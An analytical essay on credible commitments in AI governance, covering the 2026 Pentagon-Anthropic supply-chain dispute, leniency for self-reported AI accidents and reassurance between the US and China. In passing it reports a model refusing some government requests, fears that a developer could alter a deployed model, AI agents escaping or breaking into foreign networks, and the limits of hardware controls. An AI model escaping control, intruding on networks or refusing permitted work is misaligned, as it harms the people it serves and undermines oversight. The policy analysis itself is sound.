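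Suppose a government wants a developer to run a safety test, which would cost the developer 4, and to hand over some commercial secrets, which would cost it 7. The government will impose a penalty of 10 unless the developer does both. Doing both costs 11, so the developer does neither. If the government instead sets a penalty of 6 for skipping the test and 4 for withholding the secrets, the developer runs the test and accepts the penalty of 4. The government gets one of its two demands instead of none, without raising the total penalty.

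The other way is for the government to have partners who punish independently. Before Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, Israel had decided against air strikes, and the American government had limited Congress's power over sanctions relief. Pauly thinks Iran needed to know that the government it was bargaining with could keep its promises.

The same thing can happen inside one government. Suppose a regulator acting alone would punish defiance 70 percent of the time and compliance 10 percent of the time. With the same penalty and cost as before, the developer complies. The regulator then recruits two other agencies, which raises the chance of punishment for defiance to 90 percent. But each added agency has a 30 percent chance of imposing the penalty for reasons of its own. The chance that a compliant developer is punished rises to 56 percent, so the developer now refuses,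 even though defiance is more likely to be punished than before.

Pauly's main evidence comes from four states with nuclear programmes, so it applies only partly to companies. When a state surrenders its weapons, nobody can enforce the promise it received in return. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped to overthrow its leader. A domestic company, by contrast, can go to court, and the American government's dispute with Anthropic shows how much protection the courts provide.

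### What the government did to Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the source for most of what is known about the negotiations. With those limits in place, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

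In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

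| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses on Anthropic's behalf |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| 26 March | The California court suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business and one designation |
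| April | A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other designation |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts those controls |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
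| 13 October | Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

The June controls covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in response, as Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. The episode lasted 18 days.

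Meanwhile, parts of the government kept using Anthropic's products. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency and NASA deployed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, around April. After the March ruling, the General Services Administration restored Claude to its platform for federal agencies. The Pentagon itself used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In November, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

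### The Defense Department's case

The department doesn't want a supplier to decide which lawful missions its software will serve. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the military. Michael later complained that Anthropic's terms would make Claude useless to many military contractors by ruling out battlefield management and weapons development, though Anthropic describes its limits much more narrowly.

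Michael set out the security argument in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

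In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, but a refusal during combat could cause harm before anyone fixed it. The department says it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It also says that it kept negotiating after Anthropic went public, which it would not have done if it had wanted to punish speech.

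### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. The company said it accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On the security argument, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Updating the model means replacing it with a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test first. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government offered no evidence against this and later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model. The remaining dispute is whether those tests would catch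 a restriction that Anthropic had trained into a future model.

Anthropic also says the government retaliated against it for its public statements. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's refusal, and Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". The company argues in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

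### The former officials' brief

Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request in a brief of 20 October. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser. MeriTalk reports that they objected mainly to the order of events. They said officials should identify a threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and record their reasons before acting. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it, which the former officials called "the hallmark of pretext".

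They also warned that the government could lose access to useful models such as Mythos while it competes with China, and that developers might stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring a designation. Their point about the order of events rests on dated documents. Their warning about other developers is a prediction that could prove wrong, though they have long experience of procurement and intelligence. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians also supported a rehearing.

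### How two courts reached different results

The two courts applied different laws. The law before Judge Rita Lin in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that it covers hidden attacks, and that open disagreement about a contract doesn't make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and hadn't given the company a chance to respond first. But she wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

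The law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person" who may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation even if the motive is good, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". He found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, had notified the company promptly and had let it contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

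The laws' different wording explains why Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk under one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive.

Contractors still have to keep Claude out of their Defense Department work, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises, but Lin's ruling lets them use it elsewhere. The government says the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision on a rehearing by November, when *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon 2026) listed the case as ongoing.

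### Would agreeing have protected Anthropic?

If Katsas is right about the motive, the punishment was tied to a single demand, and Anthropic could have avoided it by accepting. But the government said in court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have prevented the punishment.

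That inference goes a little far, because lawyers wrote the filing months later and it doesn't show what Hegseth would have done in February. On 4 March, one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," so an agreement was apparently still possible. It is less clear whether an agreement would have ended the designation, and the company had to decide without knowing.

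Both of Pauly's problems were present. Michael's memorandum gave four reasons for one designation: the contract terms, the supposed approval role, hostility in the press and the questions about an operation. Accepting the terms would have removed only the first for certain. Several bodies could also punish Anthropic. It faced designations under two laws, so its victory against one left the other in force, and the Commerce Department could restrict its models whatever the Pentagon agreed to. Nothing in the record above shows that the June controls were a punishment for the dispute, but settling with the Pentagon would not have protected a company from them.

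Anthropic's refusal doesn't prove that the government's promise failed. The company said that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. If it valued them that highly, it would have refused however believable the promise was. The direct loss was also small, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, under 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $14 billion in February. Most of the threat's force came from the ban on doing business with military contractors, which the government later conceded had no legal basis.

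### What other developers could infer

OpenAI also wanted limits. It made its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and it says its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, wanting limits on these subjects isn't enough by itself to get a company punished. The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently because the wording of their limits differed in ways that matter to it, or because its quarrel with Anthropic was public.

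| What a developer might conclude | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon punishes any limit on military use | It designated Anthropic after the company kept two limits | OpenAI says that it has similar limits |
| The government punishes public criticism | Lin's findings; the wording of Hegseth's announcement | The D.C. Circuit found that the contract dispute was the reason |
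| Training a model to refuse tasks is legally risky | The D.C. Circuit counted it as manipulation | The ruling concerns government purchasing, and a rehearing could change it |
| A company with a model the government needs can refuse and recover | Other agencies wanted Mythos; Anthropic's revenue kept growing | The Pentagon's ban remains |

More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology. The public reacted differently, and on 28 February Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

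That is good evidence of worry among contractors and employees, but it doesn't show that a developer has weakened a safeguard or withheld a warning because of the case. Such a change would be hard to detect, since companies rarely disclose that they have withheld a warning. Researchers could look for changes by comparing companies' published limits on military use before and after February 2026, though they would have to separate the effect of the dispute from that of competition for contracts.

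The dispute could affect careful company A and evasive company C differently. C can accept any terms without disclosing its doubts about its own model. If A sees C rewarded for this, it has a reason to do the same, and the government will hear less about what the models can't do safely.

### Protecting companies that report their own failures

A promise is especially valuable to a company that has had an accident nobody else knows about. Pauly points out that a target may refuse to admit anything for fear that doing so will provoke punishment. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein's government tried to admit no more about its weapons programmes than it thought its opponents already knew. Britain and the United States eased the same fear in Libya by sharing some of their intelligence. A regulator that has detected suspicious traffic from a company's servers could likewise tell the company what it has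 seen, so that confirming it carries little extra risk.

The size of the penalty for a reported accident also matters. Suppose a company considers only the penalties, the government discovers 30 percent of hidden accidents, and a precaution that costs 1 would cut the chance of an accident from 30 to 10 percent.

| Penalty if reported | Penalty if hidden and discovered | What the company does after an accident | What the precaution saves it | Does it buy the precaution? |
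|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Hides it, expecting to lose 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 | 10 | Reports it and loses 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 6 | 30 | Reports it and loses 6 | 1.2 | Yes |

Under near-immunity, the company reports the accident but has even less reason to prevent the next one. The third policy does better because it keeps a substantial penalty for the accident and a much larger expected penalty for hiding it. A government that cannot raise the penalty for concealment may have to accept near-immunity and require the precaution directly.

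The protection should cover penalties only. A company that reports an escape by its agents should still have to repair its systems and compensate the victims. It should also lose the protection if it reports only after learning that investigators or journalists are about to reveal the escape, since the government would then be waiving penalties in exchange for information it was about to get anyway.

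A regulator's promise of leniency may not protect a developer if other authorities can still sue. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators. A federal regulator that had promised leniency could not have stopped the state from suing unless federal law barred the suit. A national law could limit how states use voluntary reports, but it would also weaken their power to act when the federal government does nothing. A regulator that cannot bind the states should tell companies so before they report.

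### Designs that make a promise believable

Each of the following designs makes it harder for a government to punish a developer that has complied, but also takes away some freedom the government might later need.

| Design | Why a developer would trust the government more | What flexibility the government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria for imposing and lifting a penalty | It can check whether it is safe | The government may be unable to act against a danger that the criteria missed |
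| One penalty per demand | Meeting one demand brings relief even if it refuses another | The government can't use a severe penalty to win minor concessions |
| Reasons given first | It can correct an error before the damage occurs | The government acts later, and a dishonest company can hide evidence |
| Independent review | Someone outside the dispute can cancel the penalty | Judges may overrule experts, and officials may have to reveal secrets |
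| End dates | The penalty lapses unless officials justify it again | Companies may wait it out, and staff must return to old cases |
| Lower penalties for failures that companies report themselves | It can admit an accident without risking the maximum | The government gives up part of a penalty that it could have imposed |

Written criteria help only if they are narrow enough for a company to tell whether it meets them. The law the D.C. Circuit applied was public, but few companies would have guessed that "manipulate" covered a safety restriction the supplier had disclosed. The law's broad wording also let the department respond to a problem Congress may not have foreseen in 2018. A legislature could keep some of that flexibility by letting officials add criteria that apply only to later conduct.

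With separate penalties, the Pentagon could have ended its own use of Claude over the contract terms and kept the designation for cases where it had evidence of sabotage. It argued in court that ending its contracts would not remove Claude from subcontractors' products. A ban limited to those products would have addressed that concern without threatening Anthropic's other business.

If the government had given its reasons first, Anthropic could have answered the claim that it could switch off an installed model. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding. According to Anthropic's petition, the D.C. Circuit majority considered the procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed the decision. Even if that is right, it should hardly reassure other developers, because a chance to respond is of little use if nothing they say can affect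 the decision.

Independent review can also come too late. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 204 days after that order. In April the court had refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A smaller developer might not survive a wait that long. Faster review would protect it better, but judges would have less time to understand the technology.

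Some evidence for end dates comes from war crimes prosecutions. Pauly cites research which found that armed groups attacked fewer civilians after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to them. When the court didn't lift the indictments, attacks returned to their earlier level. A permanent penalty gives a company no reason to improve, and both of the Pentagon's measures in California were permanent. An end date should come with conditions for ending the penalty sooner, because otherwise the company will wait for it to expire.

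An emergency shutdown order can't wait for any of this, but the law could make it lapse after, say, 14 days unless the regulator has published its reasons and an independent reviewer has confirmed them. The Pentagon cited an urgent need to act against Anthropic, yet it allowed six months to replace Claude. Replacing software takes time even when the danger is real, but the department could have used the first two weeks to hear the company's response.

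## Reassuring rival governments about a country's own AI developers

Unlike a company dealing with its own government, a rival government has no court it can ask to enforce a promise. If the United States promises China never to use AI to dominate other countries, Chinese leaders have to judge for themselves whether it will keep its word, and they may decide that attacking first is safer than trusting it.

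### Why a rival may see companies as part of the state

The leading American developers are private companies, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives three reasons why a rival government may not treat them as private. The US government can buy what they build, as it did in 2025 when the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also take closer control of the companies as their systems become more powerful. Even if it keeps its distance, a rival may not believe that it has. For example, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

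The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic probably strengthened that impression. Anthropic kept its limits on military use, but the defence secretary had threatened to compel it to drop them. A rival government can't rely on a company's restraint if the company's own government might override it. One company's restraint isn't enough either, because if A trains its models to refuse to attack other countries and C doesn't, the government can use C's.

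A rival has most reason to fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States will use it to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that expected this, rightly or wrongly, might attack while it still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. The fear may be mistaken, because a state would have to be nearly safe from retaliation before it could make such a threat, and nobody knows whether AI could make it that safe. Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

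Patell and Guest therefore suggest a strategy of restraint, in which the United States shows that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if it could. This would give a rival less reason to sabotage an American AI project, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the rival's ability to do so. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States too, because even a war it won would be extremely damaging, though some Americans may see the strategy as a concession to an adversary. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

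### How much doubt keeps a rival from attacking

Suppose domination would cost the rival 100 and a preventive conflict would cost it 20. If it cares only about its average loss, it attacks when

chance of domination × 100 > 20.

The rival government therefore holds back from conflict as long as it puts the chance of domination below 20 percent. In general, the threshold is the harm from conflict divided by the harm from domination.

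A rival can doubt that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, and that the United States would use it for domination. Each doubt lowers the rival's estimate of the risk. For example, a rival might see a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States gets it if it is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States then uses it against the rival. The rival would put the chance of domination at 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 percent, and hold back.

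| Situation | Advantage is possible | United States gets it | United States uses it | Chance of domination | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50% | 60% | 50% | 15% | Holds back |
| More hostile American leaders | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% | Attacks |
| A technical breakthrough | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% | Attacks |
| The same breakthrough, with more trust | 90% | 80% | 25% | 18% | Holds back |

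The United States doesn't have to convince its rival completely, because the rival has other doubts that help hold it back. But a reassurance that is good enough today may fail after a breakthrough, when the rival has fewer of those doubts. It is therefore best to build trust before a breakthrough happens.

These figures assume that a preventive attack always works. If it had only an even chance of stopping the American project, the threshold would rise to 40 percent, because the rival would suffer the full harm of a conflict to remove half the danger. An attack that did the rival less harm would lower the threshold. If the rival could reliably stop the project with covert sabotage, at a harm to itself of only 5, the threshold would fall to 5 percent.

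The promise may not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up within ten years only needs to believe that the promise will hold until then.

### A model of restraint

Patell and Guest adapt a standard model of how states signal their intentions. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage. It is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. The game then has three steps:

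1. The leading state sends a signal that costs *m*, or sends none.
2. The rival sees this and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
3. If the rival held back, the leading state gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate the rival.

In a conflict, each side loses *c* (20 in this example). Under domination, the rival loses 100, an aggressive state gains *V* (here 50), and a restrained state gains nothing. If neither happens, both sides get 0. The leading state also loses something by signaling, and the four kinds of signal differ in when it must take that loss.

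| Signal | Example | Pays *m* if the rival attacks | Pays *m* if it dominates the rival | Pays *m* if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge, which hurts its reputation if it breaks it | No | Yes | No |
| Sunk cost | Money it spends at once and can't recover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installment cost | The future upkeep of a foreign base | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Assets that it hands over and gets back if it keeps its word | Yes | Yes | No |

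Sunk costs can't show that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would pay any amount that a restrained one would. Suppose the rival attacks any state that doesn't pay for the signal. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid losing that much in a conflict. An aggressive state would pay up to 70 to avoid the same loss and later gain 50. If the signal costs 10, both pay. If it costs 30, only the aggressive state pays.

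The contract separated A from C because delay hurt the evasive company more than the careful one. Here the signal is equally burdensome for both types of state, and the aggressive state has more reason to send it because it wants the reward more. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work because the leading state pays only if it breaks its pledge. If that costs 30, an aggressive state still comes out 20 ahead by dominating its rival. If it costs 50 or more, domination is no longer worthwhile. The condition is therefore

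*m* ≥ *V*.

The rival still can't tell which type of state it faces, but it no longer needs to know. The same condition applies to reducible costs.

A signal that doesn't meet this condition can still help if the rival isn't sure how much the leading state wants dominance. A penalty of 30 would deter a state that stood to gain 25, which may be enough to bring the chance of domination below the rival's threshold.

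Patell and Guest find one case in which tied hands would let the rival tell the two types of state apart. An aggressive state might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were also at least 70, that state would refuse to make the pledge. Its refusal would show the rival that it was aggressive, but would also lead to war.

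### When power or leaders change

A penalty that looks large today may look small to a country once it has a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If AI made the United States ten times richer, a fixed financial penalty that now seems enormous would matter far less. Damage to its reputation might matter less too, because other countries punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, and the United States might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

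The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, because new leaders take over or power changes the old ones. Suppose the rival is certain that today's leaders are restrained but thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year that aggressive leaders will permanently replace them. If the advantage is certain to arrive in four years, there is a 19 percent chance that aggressive leaders will control it, and the rival holds back. If it arrives a year later, that chance rises to 23 percent, and the rival attacks.

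Patell and Guest use a similar calculation to show that tied hands can fail, but the failure also requires that later leaders want dominance more than the pledge's designers expected, or that the penalty shrinks. Otherwise, a penalty larger than *V* would restrain an aggressive successor too. A pledge that works only because the current president is trustworthy is much more fragile than one backed by such a penalty.

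### Guarantees that remove the option

The United States could instead make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or that have those abilities but refuse to use them even when the government asks.

If the rival were sure of such a guarantee, it would have nothing left to fear. Four problems make that unlikely at present:

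- Developers can't yet make their models refuse reliably.
- The rival would have to check every advanced system it knew about, and also make sure that there were no secret ones.
- A system that can't attack anyone may still help scientists invent something that can.
- AI systems help to build their successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. A method for fixing a system's behaviour that firmly could also fix the wrong behaviour.

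Weapons could have similar limits. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. It would have to determine whether an attack had happened, and both its owner and the enemy would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a certain border is simpler, since it only has to determine its location. But even a perfect shield would not reassure rivals if the rest of the arsenal had no such limits.

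### What the proposed measures could achieve

**Model specifications.** A model specification describes how a developer wants its model to behave. American developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. This would be easy, but a rival government would see only the public document and couldn't check which version the military was using. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily train such a rule out of it. A public procedure for changing the specification would help more, because a developer that wanted to drop the rule would have to either face an outcry or remove it secretly and risk being exposed.

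American law is also an obstacle. In Anthropic's case, an appeals court decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating a product. A company that added a sovereignty rule on its own might therefore lose its military contracts. The government itself would have to ask every developer for the rule.

**Limits built into chips.** A more ambitious idea is to put a second, tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it could do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series of reports on this technology, discuss using it for sovereignty guarantees and to preserve a balance of power, which would stop any state from gaining a decisive advantage in the first place.

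China would have good reason to suspect a hidden weakness in an American processor design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could make its own processor for the device, which would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Inspectors from both sides would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices.

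Randomly testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single compromised device. One may be enough to extract a model and run it elsewhere, so random tests are much better at exposing a large secret training project than at stopping a leak. The technology may also need several more years of development before it can reassure anyone.

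**Oversight of the use of force.** American presidents have sometimes used limited force without asking Congress first, reporting it within 48 hours and ending it within 60 days. They have also argued that some operations don't count as hostilities. A president can sometimes limit notice of covert action to eight congressional leaders. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require consultation before any use of force, tighten the rules on covert action and demand fuller reports on secret weapons that AI helped to develop.

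More people would then have to go along with an attempt at domination. In the breakthrough example, if Congress would stop half of all attempts, the chance of domination would fall from 36 to 18 percent, and the rival would hold back. But the wording of the law matters. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces for more than a week, and an attack by AI might fall outside that definition because it could take an hour and involve no soldiers.

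New rules could also alarm the rival by suggesting that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. In the starting example, suppose the rules lower the rival's estimate of hostile intent from 50 to 40 percent but raise its estimate that a decisive advantage is possible from 50 to 70 percent. The chance of domination then rises from 15 to 17 percent.

**Assets in escrow.** A country could put something valuable in escrow, where a third party holds it and returns it only if the country keeps a promise. This works like the deposit that a developer would forfeit by releasing an uncertified system. If the deposit is money, an aggressive state could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer computer chips, which the United States could keep in another country indefinitely and use over the internet. If the United States broke its promise, the host country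 could seize or destroy the chips.

Escrow is the most promising of these measures in theory, because the United States could add chips until the potential loss exceeded *V*. In practice, nobody knows how large *V* is, and a country with advanced AI might replace the chips quickly or take them back by force. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a milder precedent for automatic punishment. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

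### One statement, two audiences

Public reassurance reaches people besides the rival's leaders. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons model a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't, and who sends a message that doesn't itself affect anyone's payoff. Each listener then chooses an action, and the speaker cares about both actions. Farrell and Gibbons ask how speaking privately or publicly affects whether the message is believable.

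Suppose the American government is either conciliatory or firm. D's government will prepare to sabotage American projects if it thinks the United States is firm, and D's managers will steal a model from A if they think the United States is conciliatory. A conciliatory American government gains 6 if D's government doesn't prepare sabotage and 4 if D's managers don't steal. A firm one gains 4 if D's government doesn't prepare sabotage and 6 if D's managers don't steal.

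| The government's real type | Payoff if both listeners believe it is conciliatory | Payoff if both believe it is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 6 | 4 |
| Firm | 4 | 6 |

Speaking only to D's government, either type would claim to be conciliatory, and speaking only to D's managers, either would claim to be firm, so neither claim would be informative. When the speaker addresses both audiences publicly, each type does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience gives the speaker a reason to be honest with the other.

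D's government believes the honest reassurance because it encourages D to steal, which a firm government wouldn't risk. The reassurance therefore works, but it also weakens the threat to D.

A message that would be believed in private can also lose its credibility when a second audience hears it. Suppose a conciliatory government gains 3 when D's government knows its real type, and a firm one gains 2. Each would tell D's government the truth in private. But if both also gain 5 whenever D's managers think they are firm, a conciliatory government will claim to be firm in public, so neither audience can believe a public claim of firmness. Sending the message privately may not solve this, because D answers to its government and may soon hear of the message.

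Even a small loss of credibility can make a threat fail. Suppose D would gain 4 by stealing a model and would face a penalty of 10 if punished. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance of punishment, so the expected penalty is 5, which is more than the gain, and D holds back. The American president then announces that he wants calm relations and won't harm the rival's AI industry. If D lowers its estimate to 30 percent, the expected penalty falls to 3, which is less than the gain, so D steals the model.

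A narrower promise would do less damage. The president could say that the United States won't use AI to threaten the rival's survival but will still punish any company that steals a model. He could add that the punishment will end when the theft stops, which would make the threat more effective. D might still suspect that a president who wants good relations will overlook a theft, so he would have to punish the next theft to be believed.

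### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have tried some diplomacy for this purpose. In 2024, American officials went to Switzerland to discuss the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two countries nevertheless agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in further talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

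The US and China held their first AI dialogue under Trump during trade talks in September 2026, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on its term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

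Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

The September announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to reveal, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. By 17 November neither government had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

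In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent's unauthorised entry into computers in the other country would be a likely reason for an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to require its own developers to report serious incidents.

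Suppose AI agents from an American developer break into a Chinese network, and Chinese investigators think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The investigators expect the United States to report every accident, and to pass off half of its deliberate attacks as accidents. A report of an accident would then lower their suspicion of a deliberate attack from 50 to 33 percent, but silence would raise it to 100 percent. The American government might be silent only because it doesn't know yet. After Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI took four days to connect the attack to its own agents. During a similar delay, the American government would have nothing to report, and China could wrongly conclude that the attack was deliberate. The two governments should therefore agree not to treat early silence as evidence of a deliberate attack, and should make their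 developers report quickly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government explained how anyone would monitor this. China's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise also wouldn't rule out using AI for domination, because a human could order it.

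American actions were less reassuring. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Such rules may be a sensible way to slow D, but they can also make a lasting American lead look more likely. In the starting example, if the rules raised the rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive American advantage from 60 to 85 percent, its estimate of the chance of domination would rise from 15 to 21 percent. The United States would then have to offer more reassurance about how it would use its lead.

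In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The first statement could reassure China, and the second could reassure America's Asian allies. The two are compatible, since a country can limit a rival's influence without threatening its survival. But Chinese officials can't tell from Colby's remarks whether the United States would stop short of a decisive advantage in AI.

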